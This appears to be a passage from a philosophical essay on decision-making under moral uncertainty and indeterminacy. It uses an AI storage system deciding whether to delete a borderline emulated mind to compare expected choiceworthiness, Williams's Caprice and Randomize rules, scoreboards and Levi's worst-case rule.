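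Williams states his view about moral uncertainty without arguing for it. He refers to a debate over whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing, and sides with those who think it doesn't. On their view, someone who poisons a rival because she sees nothing wrong with poisoning has no excuse, whereas someone who didn't know that the cup contained poison may have one. But deciding whom to blame is different from deciding what to do. Williams is looking for an "ought" that can guide people who lack information, and an AI that doesn't know whether deleting the file is right can't follow the advice to delete it if and only if deleting it is right. He allows that there is a separate question about what a rational agent who wants to act morally should do when she doesn't know what morality requires, and the designers of the storage system need an answer to that question.

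### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that we should handle moral uncertainty in the same way as factual uncertainty, at least when we can compare values across moral theories. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option according to a particular theory. Expected choiceworthiness works like expected value, with moral theories in place of possible outcomes. If c(t) is our credence in theory t, and t(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory, then

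EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a).

Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.25 that the correct principle protects stored minds. Then deletion scores −15, as before, and the AI should keep the file whether its uncertainty is about facts or about morality.

MacAskill and colleagues support this equal treatment with an example much like the emulation. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person in the morally relevant sense. If only factual uncertainty mattered, she might have good reason to spend a lot finding out which kind she had before deciding, a conclusion MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

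If they are right, the designers of the storage system don't have to decide whether its uncertainty is factual or moral. But Sophie assumes there is an answer she doesn't know, whichever kind of uncertainty she has. The example gives no reason to treat her like someone who knows that the meaning of "person" leaves the case open.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to speak of the chance that a moral principle is true, even if moral principles are necessarily true or necessarily false. Their example is a bet that pays a dollar if the 1000th decimal digit of π is 7. The digit could not have been different, but if you haven't worked it out, you should be willing to pay ten cents for the bet. Epistemicists need a similar argument, because truths about heaps are also necessary.

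The main rival to expected choiceworthiness is to act on the more probable view. Since the AI is 75% confident that the file is not protected, it would delete the file. This ignores how much more the AI stands to lose if it is wrong (90 units) than to gain if it is right (10 units). MacAskill and colleagues give a moral version of Jill's choice to show why this seems reckless. Susan thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters and that it doesn't. One of her options is extremely wrong if it matters, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. She should choose the third even though she is certain it isn't the best option, but a rule that follows a single theory could never recommend it.

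"The more probable view" is also ambiguous. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.25 in a principle that protects stored minds and 0.15 in each of five principles that do not. The first principle is more probable than any other, so an AI that followed its favourite theory would keep the file. If its designers counted the other five as versions of one theory, it would delete the file. MacAskill and colleagues raise this problem with two slightly different forms of utilitarianism. An AI can avoid it by choosing the option most likely to be right, which here is deletion however we count the principles. But it would still be ignoring the stakes.

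Even this result depends on what "right" means. MacAskill and colleagues generally call an option permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy. In this sense, keeping a file that isn't a person is wrong because it wastes 10 units. In the ordinary sense, though, merely failing to clear some storage isn't wrong, so keeping the file is permissible on every principle. An AI that chose the option most likely to be permissible would then keep it.

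### Putting moral principles on one scale

The figure of −15 assumes that both moral principles measure value in the same units. A theory's choiceworthiness numbers represent how it ranks options, including risky ones. Multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so the size of the unit seems arbitrary, but it affects the result when we combine the theory with another. The table shows the value of deletion on three scales. Keeping the file is worth 0 on all of them.

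| Scale | Stored minds not protected (credence 0.75) | Stored minds protected (credence 0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 10 | −90 | −15 |
| Numbers for the protective principle divided by 10 | 10 | −9 | 5.25 |
| Both principles stretched to a range of 100 | 100 | −100 | 50 |

Some philosophers like the idea of giving every theory the same range between its best and worst options, because then no theory has more influence than its credence warrants. But when there are only two options, this makes the stakes equal on every theory that prefers one of them, so the AI would always follow the more probable view, which is what expected choiceworthiness was meant to improve on.

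MacAskill and colleagues reject this approach, using theories that differ only in what they count as valuable. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals, valuing each animal life at half a human life. A world with 100 humans and 800 other animals is then worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. The theories agree about humans, so it is natural to give a human life the same value on both. If we instead scaled both theories to a range of 100, the 100 humans would be worth 100 on the first theory and only 20 on the second. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

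The principles about the emulation also match on living humans and differ on what else counts, which is a good reason to use the original units. But a principle can protect stored minds less strongly than living humans, just as the second utilitarian counts an animal for half as much as a human. Suppose the principle counts the deletion of an incomplete, paused mind as a loss of only 30 units. Deletion then has an expected value of 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5, and the AI should delete the file. The AI would have to be uncertain about how much a stored mind matters as well as whether it counts.

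Other theories have less in common. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from Brian Hedden in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we are unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and treat a unit of one as equal to a unit of the other, we should support the policy unless we are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden thinks this is crazy. An AI could have a similar problem with a principle it considers very unlikely. If the principle counted destroying a stored mind as a loss of a million units, a credence of one in 50,000 would be enough to make the AI keep the file.

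MacAskill and colleagues conclude that we can sometimes compare values across theories, but perhaps not always. They propose methods based on voting for theories that can't be compared.

### Moral uncertainty in AI research

AI researchers use several of these methods, but they don't all mean the same thing by a moral credence. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) treat it as the proportion of people who support a theory, so 0.25 would mean that a quarter of the population wants to protect stored minds. That proportion may differ from both the share of precisifications that include the file and the AI's confidence that the file is a person.

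Szabo and Modgil argue that these credences should also depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can fight the fire in only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that could keep many diabetics alive if the blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power, so its prediction about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates the insulin room, but not the patient's room.

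If the weights given to theories vary between options, an option can lose even when every theory ranks it higher. Suppose one theory scores options A and B at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. If the theories have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.9 and 0.1 for B, A scores 2.8 and B wins with 8.2. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks higher should win. Szabo and Modgil think this is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups, and that the violation is not necessarily a fault.

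A simpler explanation is that the robot wrongly lets its doubts about the blockade change the weight it gives utilitarianism. Those doubts concern a fact, so they could instead lower its confidence that the insulin will save lives, just as Jill's doubts lower her confidence that a drug will cure her patient. The robot could then give utilitarianism the same weight in both rooms.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a method that lets a system's owners, regulators and other stakeholders rank moral theories by priority. Where one theory has strict priority over another, the lower one matters only if the higher one ranks the options equally. The storage system would keep the file no matter how much space it took up if a theory that protects stored minds came first, but would delete it to save a single unit if that theory came second. A strict order avoids comparing units, but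 it provides no way to weigh a small chance of a great loss against a likely gain.

*MET* (2026), which concerns moral reasoning by language models, includes a prompt that asks a model to select principles for thinking about a situation. The options for moral uncertainty include choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and "maximin", which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. For the emulation, the most probable answer is to delete the file. The other two methods favour keeping it, because deletion has an expected value of −15 and a worst outcome of −90. Two models with the same credences and values could therefore reach opposite decisions by selecting different methods.

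### Small improvements

Suppose you are donating to charity and can pay with either of two credit cards. If neither is better, it makes sense to use the card whose company adds 0.5% to your donation. But if you have a bag of goods to give away and can't choose between an arts charity and a homeless charity, an extra penny for the arts charity would not help you decide.

According to Chang, it is permissible to choose either charity in a case like this. If you were just uncertain which was better, and had exact credences, either choice would be permissible only if the two had equal expected value. An extra penny for one charity should then break the tie, but it doesn't. Williams says this might be a reason to think that something other than ordinary uncertainty is involved.

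The storage system could face the same problem. With a credence of 0.25, it would be indifferent if deleting the file saved 25 units, because the expected loss is also 25. If deletion saved 26 units, it should delete the file. But an engineer who was torn at 25 would probably not think that one more unit settled the matter.

Philosophers also use examples like the two charities to argue that some options are not comparable. The small-improvement argument goes as follows:

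1. Neither gift is better than the other.
2. The arts gift with an extra penny is better than the arts gift alone.
3. The arts gift with an extra penny is not better than the homeless gift.
4. If the two original gifts were equally good, the arts gift with an extra penny would be better than the homeless gift.
5. So the two original gifts are not equally good, and neither is better.

Epistemicists can reply that we don't know that both line 1 and line 3 are true. They hold that if "better" is vague, there is a sharp boundary between the gifts that are better than the homeless gift and those that aren't, but we can't know where it is. One of the original gifts may be better, or they may be exactly equal, in which case the penny makes a difference we can't detect. On this view, people who accept the argument wrongly conclude that there is no ranking because they don't know what it is.

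Epistemicists also argue against the view that a whole range of gifts can be incomparable in generosity. Suppose one gift is just generous enough to count as generous, and another falls just short. A generous gift is more generous than one that isn't generous, so the first is more generous than the second, even if they are so close in generosity and so different in other ways that nobody could tell. Pairs like this could occur throughout the supposedly incomparable range.

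This reply assumes that hard choices involve vagueness, which Chang denies. It also doesn't fully answer the problem about ordinary uncertainty. Even if one gift is better, a donor who doesn't know which still has to choose. If her credences are exact, an extra penny will break any tie between the gifts' expected values. An epistemicist could say that exact ties are rare, so the penny seldom matters. Or the epistemicist could give the donor a range of credences, so that each gift still has the higher expected value on some of them after the penny is added, though Schoenfield has argued against using ranges in this way.

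Other philosophers reject the small-improvement argument without relying on hidden boundaries. Gustafsson (2013) argues that it fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that it works only for people who already have a reason to prefer transitivity to completeness. Completeness is the principle that for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Line 4 depends on transitivity, since it requires that whatever is better than one of two equally good gifts is also better than the other. Someone could therefore keep completeness by rejecting transitivity.

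Williams shows how indeterminacy could explain why the penny makes no difference. Suppose the arts gift would produce 20 units of artistic value, and the homeless gift would relieve 25 units of suffering. The weights of art and relieving suffering add up to 1, and it is indeterminate where between 0.4 and 0.6 the weight of art lies. If it is 0.4, the arts gift scores 8 and the homeless gift 15. If it is 0.6, they score 12 and 10. Adding 1 to the arts gift's score makes the scores 9 and 15 in the first case and 13 and 10 in the second, so it is still indeterminate which gift is better.

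The same thing can happen when there is no conflict between kinds of value. In another of Williams's cases, Alpha will get her holiday whatever happens, but she must choose whether Omega works for it or a stranger, Beta, does a much lighter job. She should choose Omega if she is Omega, because she would then be working for her own holiday, and otherwise Beta, who would suffer less. Cutting Beta's work from a day to 23 hours doesn't help Alpha decide, because it is still indeterminate whether she is Omega.

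The emulation case works the same way if "person" has no hidden boundary. When deleting the file saves 25 units, deletion is worth −75 on the capacity precisification and 25 on the other three. Saving one more unit raises these values to −74 and 26. Deletion is still worse than keeping the file on one precisification and better on three, so the extra unit doesn't settle whether to delete the file unless the AI has a reason to average the four values.

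## How should an agent choose when there is no fact to be uncertain about?

If "person" has no hidden boundary, the storage system can still work out what deletion is worth on each precisification, but it must then turn those four values into one decision. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, proposes a way to do this without averaging. On his theory, two agents with the same information and values may choose differently without making a mistake, and so may one agent on two occasions.

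### The Cabinet

The theory's main example uses Peter van Inwagen's Cabinet, the machine from the holiday story. The machine leaves it indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. This time Alpha cares only about what happens to herself. Before she goes in, a broker offers her an investment that costs about 100 dollars now and will pay Omega thousands. If she refuses, she will spend the money on a few last nights of partying.

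Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100. Any years she has afterwards add 100, the riches add another 100, and the party adds 10. If she invests and is Omega, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If she invests and is not Omega, she has only the short life, worth −100. The other two outcomes work the same way:

| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
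| Reject | 10 | −90 |

Suppose the machine instead had a 50% chance of leaving a person unharmed and a 50% chance of destroying them and building somebody new. The expected value of investing would then be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and that of rejecting would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. Alpha should therefore invest.

The Cabinet has the same four possible outcomes, but Alpha has no number to multiply them by. With the chancy machine, the 0.5 came from how often it destroys people. Alpha already knows exactly what the Cabinet will do to her, yet it is still indeterminate which column of the table applies to her, and she can't work out from that indeterminacy how much weight to give each column.

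To see what responses are possible, Williams imagines the broker making the offer many times with varying prizes, either to duplicates of Alpha or to Alpha herself with her memory wiped between offers. Alpha might always invest, always refuse, or invest only when the prize is above some threshold. Or she might be inconstant, sometimes investing and sometimes refusing when the prize is the same.

An earlier draft, *Decision making under indeterminacy* (2013), argues for inconstancy by eliminating the alternatives. It assumes that identity is what matters in survival, so a selfish person should care about someone's future welfare if and only if that person is her. It also assumes that indeterminacy gives us no reason to revise classical logic or bivalence. If Alpha refuses to invest however large the prize is, she acts as if she does not care about Omega's welfare, and the first assumption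 implies that she is not Omega. If she always invests, it implies that she is Omega. Both results contradict the case, in which it is indeterminate whether she is Omega.

A threshold would make sense if Alpha were merely uncertain, as an epistemicist would say. It would also make sense if "Alpha is Omega" were true to some degree, as on a view David Lewis developed, but Williams argues that degrees of truth conflict with bivalence. Anyone who accepts both assumptions and rejects epistemicism is therefore left with only inconstancy. The published version more cautiously offers the argument as a reason to explore inconstancy, and is mostly about whether a rational agent could behave that way.

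The storage system has the same four options. It could delete every file that resembles the paused emulation, keep every one, delete only when the saving is large enough, or vary its choice. But the argument against a constant response is weaker here than in Alpha's case. Alpha is perfectly selfish, so her choices show whom she takes herself to be. An AI that keeps every borderline file may just be cautious, and need not treat the files as persons in any other way.

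### Beliefs and values on each precisification

Alpha's trouble is that she has a complete physical description of what will happen but no single answer to whether she survives it. Call each complete physical description of how things might go a world. Let c(w) be her credence in world w, and let v(q, w, s) be 1 if statement q is true in that world on precisification s, and 0 if it is false. Her credence in q on that precisification is then

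P(q, s) = Σ c(w) × v(q, w, s),

where the sum covers all the worlds. Alpha is certain of one world. Her credence that she will survive is therefore 1 on a precisification on which she is Omega, and 0 on one on which she isn't. If she thought there was a 0.5 chance that the Cabinet was a bad dream from which she would certainly wake, the two figures would be 1 and 0.5.

Her values also depend on the precisification. She wants good things to happen to herself, and whether Omega's riches are good for her depends on whether she is Omega. Williams therefore represents her state of mind as a set of pairs, each containing the beliefs and values for one precisification.

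Alpha's set of credences resembles the ranges that some philosophers use for ordinary uncertainty, but a range that includes 0 and 1 normally includes everything between them, and Alpha's set has only those two values. The same is true of the storage system, whose credence that the file is a person is 1 on the capacity precisification and 0 on the other three. Since its credence is never 0.25, the expected value of −15 from the earlier calculation never appears.

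An agent can have an exact credence in a statement she knows is unsettled. Suppose the invented word "hails" is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails", and somebody is about to flip a fair coin. On either reading, her credence that the coin will land hails should be 0.5.

### Caprice and Randomize

The simplest rule for an agent with such a set is one that Brian Weatherson named Caprice. It permits an option if and only if that option has the highest expected value on at least one precisification. Alpha may invest, because that is best if she is Omega, and she may reject, because that is best if she isn't. For the storage system, the rule gives the following result:

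| | Capacity precisification | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | −90 | 10 |
| Keep the file | 0 | 0 |
| **Best option** | **Keep** | **Delete** |

Caprice permits the AI to do either, but it rules out compromises. Williams imagines a patient who is borderline between life and death. Doctors can give her treatment that is excellent but expensive, treatment that is mediocre but cheap, or none. If they were merely unsure whether she was alive, the cheap treatment might sensibly limit waste and risk. But if it is indeterminate whether she is alive, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment because it is not best on any precisification. The excellent treatment is best on the precisifications where she is alive, and no treatment is best on those where she is dead.

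Suppose the storage system could also move the file to a cheap tape, which would save 4 units but carry a 10% risk of destroying the file. Using the tape is worth 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6 on the capacity precisification and 4 on the others. An AI with a credence of 0.25 that the file is a person would assign the tape an expected value of 1.5 and prefer it to keeping or deleting the file. Caprice forbids using the tape because keeping the file is better on the capacity precisification and deleting it is better on the other three. Someone who finds the tape or the cheap treatment obviously reasonable has good reason to doubt Caprice.

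Caprice allows an agent to follow a fixed policy. An AI could always act on the capacity precisification without breaking the rule. Alpha could refuse every time because she was a pessimist, or invest only when the prize was large. Williams therefore adds a stronger rule, Randomize, under which an agent must pick each option with a probability equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. Deletion is best on three of the four, so the storage system should delete the file with probability 0.75. If it faced 1,000 identical files and made a fresh choice each time, it would delete about 750.

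Randomize handles small improvements well, because saving 26 units instead of 25 doesn't change which option is best on any precisification. But for the same reason, large changes can also make no difference. If destroying a person meant losing a million units instead of 100, the AI would still delete the file three times out of four, because deletion would still be best on three of the four precisifications, however bad it was on the fourth.

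The rule also brings back the problem of counting. If we split the biological precisification into ten, as before, the AI would delete about 923 of the 1,000 files, so whether about 170 files survive would depend on how somebody had divided up the meanings. Williams says that with infinitely many precisifications, the theory needs a measure to determine how much each group of them counts.

One argument for Randomize is that it predicts how people talk about borderline cases. If a patch of colour is red on most precisifications, people should usually call it red, and if it is red on half of them, people should be split. Randomize also explains why the premises of the sorites paradox seem true. Suppose there are 100 possible cutoffs between red and orange. The claim that the cutoff lies between two particular neighbouring patches is true on only one of them, so a speaker who follows Randomize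 will deny it 99 times out of 100. An epistemicist should think the claim very unlikely but hesitate to call it false. These predictions concern what people say when little depends on their answer, so they give no reason to expect the same odds to be right when choosing whether to destroy something.

### Choices that have to fit together

Inconstancy can leave an agent worse off if she makes several related choices. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half her money if she cancels the contract. This would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5. If she is Omega, cancelling is worth 5 and keeping the contract is worth 100. If she isn't, cancelling is worth −95 and keeping the contract is worth −100. Cancelling is therefore better on the precisifications on which she is not Omega, so Caprice permits it.

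But if Alpha invests and then cancels, she ends up with 5 or −95, when she could have had 10 or −90 by refusing at the start, so she loses 5 units whoever Omega is. If half the precisifications favour each option and she chooses independently each time, she will do this in a quarter of cases.

To prevent this, Williams introduces a scoreboard, which initially lists every precisification. Whenever the agent acts, she crosses out those on which a different act would have been better. By investing, Alpha crosses out every precisification on which she is not Omega, so cancelling is no longer permissible. Randomize works the same way, and its chances depend only on the precisifications still on the board. Williams assumes that if each choice in a series is worth making, the whole series should be too, and he notes that some philosophers dispute this.

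The scoreboard also explains what happens when a person classifies a series of colour patches in order. Suppose 99 borderline patches run from nearly red to nearly orange, with 100 possible cutoffs. A speaker who follows Randomize and sees only patch 91 has a 0.09 chance of calling it red. If she has already called the first 90 patches red, only ten cutoffs remain, and patch 91 is red on nine of them, so her chance of calling it red rises to 0.9. This fits the pressure people feel to treat each patch like the one before. It fits less well with the way people who have switched to "not red" often go back and apply the new label to the last few patches, because under the scoreboard their earlier answers would stand.

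An AI that used a scoreboard to review a series of emulations with more and more of the brain missing would behave similarly, and which files it kept would depend partly on the order of the review. If it started with the complete emulations, it would probably keep files far into the series, but if it started at the other end, it would probably delete many of those same files.

### Elga's objection

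Adam Elga raised a further problem when he commented on an early version of the paper. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting closes off neither option and earns her money, so she should obviously wait. But if Alpha knows she will later choose between the options at random, with equal chances, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if she is Omega, and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if she isn't.

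| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | −100 |
| Reject now | 10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | 56 | −94 |
| Wait, then do what is best in that column | 101 | −89 |

If she is Omega, waiting is worth 56, and investing now is better. If she isn't, waiting is worth −94, and rejecting now is better. Waiting is therefore not the best option on any precisification, so Caprice forbids it.

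Williams thinks it may be right, in the simple case, that Alpha could decide now what she will do in five minutes, which would make waiting worth the amounts in the last row. But this doesn't solve the general problem. Waiting might instead give her a chance of a much better offer if some remote event occurred, such as a particular vote at the United Nations, and real agents can't plan for every such possibility.

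He considers two answers stable. One is to treat the scoreboard purely as record-keeping. Each precisification has one best complete plan covering every situation Alpha might face, and all of these plans begin with waiting. She doesn't have to work out or adopt a whole plan, as long as each of her acts belongs to the best plan on some precisification still on the scoreboard. Her beliefs never change, and she goes on regarding it as unsettled whether she is Omega. The drawback is that, unlike in ordinary reasoning, her reasons for acting don't come only from her present beliefs and desires about the options in front of her.

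The other answer is that Alpha makes up her mind. Williams supposes that if it is indeterminate whether she is Omega, it is also indeterminate what she ought to believe and do. An act that is best on some precisification is then at least not determinately irrational, and anyone who criticised it would be relying on a different precisification with no better reason for choosing it. Alpha also assumes that she will act rationally in future, which makes waiting the best option on every precisification. On those where she is Omega, acting rationally means investing later, so she is certain that she will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others, she is certain that she will reject, and waiting is worth −89.

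This makes Alpha certain of something she knows has a chance of only 0.5. Williams replies that credences may differ from known chances when someone has information about how a chancy process will turn out, and he counts the assumption that Alpha will be rational as such information. Once Alpha has invested, she can keep believing that she acts rationally only if she drops the precisifications on which investing was a mistake. So she comes to believe that she is Omega, although she knows the belief is arbitrary.

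The choice between the two answers affects what an AI's operators can learn from it. A system that made up its mind would believe, after deleting the emulation, that it had not destroyed a person, and would presumably tell an engineer so if she asked. A system that only kept records could tell her that the case was borderline and that it had picked one of two permissible options. The second account is more accurate, so record-keeping seems the better design for an AI, even if making up one's mind is a better theory of human choice.

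Both answers allow Alpha's past choices to limit what she may do now. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (Moss 2015) defends rival theories, called time-slice theories, on which what it is rational for you to do at a given time depends only on your state of mind at that time. If Alpha has come to believe that she is Omega, that belief gives her a reason to refuse the broker's half refund. If she hasn't, her earlier investment alone gives her no reason to refuse, and she may cancel the contract even though the two choices together lose her 5 units.

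Moss supports these theories by comparing an agent torn between interpretations of her situation with one torn between values that can't be measured on one scale. Suppose a woman torn between nursing and music trains as a nurse, then leaves to become a musician. She would have been better off starting with music, but few people would call her second choice irrational for that reason. The comparison is helpful, but it is less convincing if she changes her mind every few minutes without learning anything new, which is closer to the case of a system that makes the same choice thousands of times a day.

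### Must an agent respond in any particular way?

All this assumes that there is a right way to respond to indeterminacy, which Williams (2012) had already questioned in *Indeterminacy and normative silence*. People respond very differently to different kinds of indeterminacy, and philosophers disagree about the right response even to ordinary borderline cases. To explain both facts, he suggested that what all indeterminate matters have in common is a lack of rules about what to believe. If there is no rule about whether to believe, disbelieve or doubt that the file is a person, it isn't surprising that people respond differently.

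Williams says that even if inconstancy is the right response to indeterminate survival, it may not be right for every indeterminate matter. He does think that making up one's mind is a good model for unsettled questions of law. The storage system's rule is rather like a law, so his theory may apply to it better than to the moral question of whether anyone may destroy the file.

The philosopher Matti Eklund objects that the claim about silence can mean two things. It may mean only that different kinds of indeterminacy call for different responses, but then it is hard to distinguish from a familiar view that Williams rejects, on which "indeterminacy" is a label for several unrelated phenomena. Or it may mean that indeterminacy itself places no demands on what we believe. Eklund agrees that this would be a radical claim, but thinks Williams's arguments do not adequately support it. Paganini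 rejects the claim in *Normative Rules for Indeterminacy*, arguing that human rationality and philosophical inquiry need general rules about what to believe on indeterminate matters.

If the radical claim is true, the designers of the storage system can't derive Randomize from the case being unsettled. But they also wouldn't be free to do whatever they liked. Even if there are no rules about what to believe, there may be rules about how to act, such as a duty not to take needless risks with something that may be a person.

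### One policy, many instances

Williams uses duplicates of Alpha only to find out how she is disposed to act. For software, duplicates are normal, because anyone who has a program can run many copies of it. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 files exactly like the paused emulation and runs 1,000 instances of the storage system, one for each file. The instances share a policy but not a scoreboard. The table shows the total value of three policies, with the average result for the one that involves chance:

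| Policy | Capacity precisification | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every file | −90,000 | 10,000 |
| Keep every file | 0 | 0 |
| Each instance follows Randomize | −67,500 | 7,500 |

Each instance, considered alone, does nothing that Williams would forbid, but the policy as a whole is not best on any precisification. If the files are persons, the data centre has destroyed about 750 of them, and if they are not, it has wasted storage on about 250. This is a compromise like the mediocre treatment, and Caprice forbids it to anyone choosing among policies.

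So whether the inconstancy is acceptable depends on who is choosing. If 1,000 unrelated people each had one such file, it might be reasonable for some to keep theirs and others to delete theirs. But one group of designers decides how all the instances will behave. For the designers, the 1,000 deletions and refusals are parts of a single course of action, which Williams himself says should fit together.

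There is a second reason the designers can't simply adopt Randomize. Suppose the broker offers Alpha 1 unit to let a fair coin decide whether she invests. The coin is worth 56 or −94, the same as waiting and choosing at random, and on every precisification either investing now or rejecting now is better. Since there is no later choice, neither of the two answers to Elga helps. Williams therefore accepts that Alpha may choose at random but may not choose to randomise, because choosing at random means taking a side that binds her later, while flipping the coin leaves her neutral, with nothing to cross off the scoreboard.

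This distinction is difficult to apply to software. An engineer who writes code that draws a random number and deletes the file three times out of four has clearly chosen to randomise. That choice is worth −67.5 per file on the capacity precisification and 7.5 on the others, and on each precisification the engineer had a better option. The instance that runs the code may still be choosing at random, but that doesn't seem to excuse the engineer.

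The instances could also undo each other's work. Suppose the disk holding a file is failing. Repairing it costs 5 units, and without the repair the file will be lost, with the same result as deletion. Repair is best only on the capacity precisification, so an instance that follows Randomize will repair the disk with probability 0.25. If another instance later considers the file without knowing about the repair, it will delete the file with probability 0.75. For about 188 of 1,000 such files, the data centre would spend 5 units on the repair and then delete the file.

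Repeated requests cause a more serious problem. Deletion is permanent, but an operator who wants a file gone can ask a fresh instance after each refusal. The file has a 0.25 chance of surviving one request, about 0.06 of surviving two and less than 0.02 of surviving three. Randomize was supposed to give the capacity precisification a quarter of the influence, but repeated requests leave that precisification with almost none.

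A shared scoreboard would solve these problems. The first instance would choose at random and the rest would follow it, so there would be a 0.75 chance that the data centre deleted all 1,000 files and a 0.25 chance that it kept them all. The expected number of deletions would still be 750, but the data centre would always do what is best on some precisification. The scoreboard has to be in place from the start, because an instance that joined later might find a log in which some instances had deleted files and others had refused to delete identical ones. It would then have to cross out all four precisifications, leaving none to act on.

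The unshared version is hard to defend as a fair lottery, because the data centre can store all 1,000 files. Drawing lots for organs gives each patient a chance when a hospital has too few for everyone. If the relatives of one emulation asked why it was gone when an identical one had survived, the operators could cite only the policy, not a shortage. A shared scoreboard treats all the files alike, but it makes the fate of all of them depend on one arbitrary choice. People with the authority to fix a precisification could at least take responsibility for that choice.

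### The worst-case rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an agent instead choose, from the options that Caprice permits, the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, Alpha should reject the broker's offer, because the worst result is −90 if it rejects and −100 if it invests. The storage system should keep the file, because the worst result is 0 if it keeps the file and −90 if it deletes it.

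This rule produces consistent behaviour without a scoreboard. All 1,000 instances would keep their files, and an operator would gain nothing by asking again. On one interpretation Williams mentions, Caprice settles which acts are permissible, and Levi's rule describes what an agent must do to avoid being reckless. An AI could then follow both, though it would have to give up Randomize.

The drawback of so much caution is that the data centre gives up 10,000 units for nothing if the files are not persons. The AI would also keep a file when deleting it would save 99 units, whereas an AI with a credence of 0.25 that the file was a person would delete it for anything over 25. A single precisification can also determine the choice. If only one in 1,000 counted the file as a person, Randomize would keep it one time in 1,000, but the worst-case rule would keep it every time. Designers who used the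 rule would therefore need to be much more careful about which precisifications they admitted, and the word "admissible" is itself vague.

The worst-case rule sometimes ranks two options equally. Suppose the storage is failing and the AI can save only one of the two other emulations mentioned earlier, the complete but paused one or the running but incomplete one, and losing either frees 10 units. Deleting the paused one destroys a person on the completeness and capacity precisifications, and deleting the running one does so on the activity and capacity precisifications, so the worst result is −90 either way. Caprice permits both choices, so unless the designers have picked one in advance, two instances faced with the same pair may delete different emulations.

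## Can the rule be rewritten, or the borderline case avoided?

The storage system needs a special method of choosing only if its rule leaves open what to do with the paused emulation. Whoever writes the rule might be able to prevent that by including an instruction for borderline cases. The rule would then settle what the AI must do, even if it remained unsettled whether the file is a person. Williams mentions a ban on breaking promises that automatically lapses in borderline cases, so you could ignore your drunken words to Mary and vote for whomever you liked. He also points out that, on some theories of vagueness, adding the word "true" to a rule has a similar effect.

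### The bower bird

Williams imagines a bower bird that values only blue things. N blue things already exist, and nothing is borderline blue. The bird can do nothing, which is worth N; peck right, which creates one clearly blue object and is worth N + 1; or peck left, which creates two borderline blue objects. Pecking left is worth N + 2 if the new objects are blue and N if they are not, so it seems unsettled which way the bird should peck.

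We can state the bird's values in two ways:

- **Rule 1:** an outcome is worth N if and only if it contains exactly N blue things.
- **Rule 2:** an outcome is worth N if and only if it contains exactly N things of which it is true that they are blue.

If a thing is blue exactly when it is true that it is blue, the two rules always give the same number. But people who think that borderline statements are neither true nor false have to give up that equivalence, as Williamson's argument for bivalence showed. For them, the value of pecking left is still unsettled under rule 1. Under rule 2, the new objects add nothing because it isn't true that they are blue, so the bird should peck right.

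Other theories give different results. If borderline statements are both true and false, it is true that each new object is blue, so pecking left is worth N + 2 and the bird should peck left. For theories on which truth comes in degrees, Williams replaces rule 2 with a third rule, which adds up the degrees to which things are blue. If both new objects are blue to degree 0.6, pecking left is worth N + 1.2, which is better than pecking right. If both are blue to degree 0.4, pecking left is worth only N + 0.8, and pecking right is better.

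Suppose the storage system loses 100 units only if the statement "the system has destroyed a person" is true. One way to measure the degree of truth of "the file is a person" is to take the share of precisifications on which it is true, which is 0.25. Deletion is then worth −15, as it was under ordinary uncertainty.

| Borderline statements are | Pecking left is worth | The bird pecks | Deleting the file is worth | The AI |
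|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | N | Right | 10 | Deletes it |
| Both true and false | N + 2 | Left | −90 | Keeps it |
| True to a degree (0.6 for "blue", 0.25 for "person") | N + 1.2 | Left | −15 | Keeps it |

In the last row, the AI isn't guessing at a hidden fact, but its answer still depends on how we count precisifications.

An engineer who added "true" to the rule would therefore get a definite answer only by taking a side in an unresolved philosophical dispute about truth. The extra word makes no difference if epistemicism is correct, or on the version of supervaluationism that Williams prefers. On that version, a statement is true if it is true on the one correct precisification, but it is indeterminate which precisification is correct, so "It is true that the file is a person" is as unsettled as "the file is a person".

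The position of "true" in a rule can also affect whether you have obeyed it. Suppose you promise your family not to work at weekends, then spend Saturday doing something that is a borderline case of work. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, you have obeyed the rule "never make it true that you have broken a promise". But you have disobeyed the rule "if you promise something, make it true", because it isn't true that you didn't work.

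### Strict and permissive wordings

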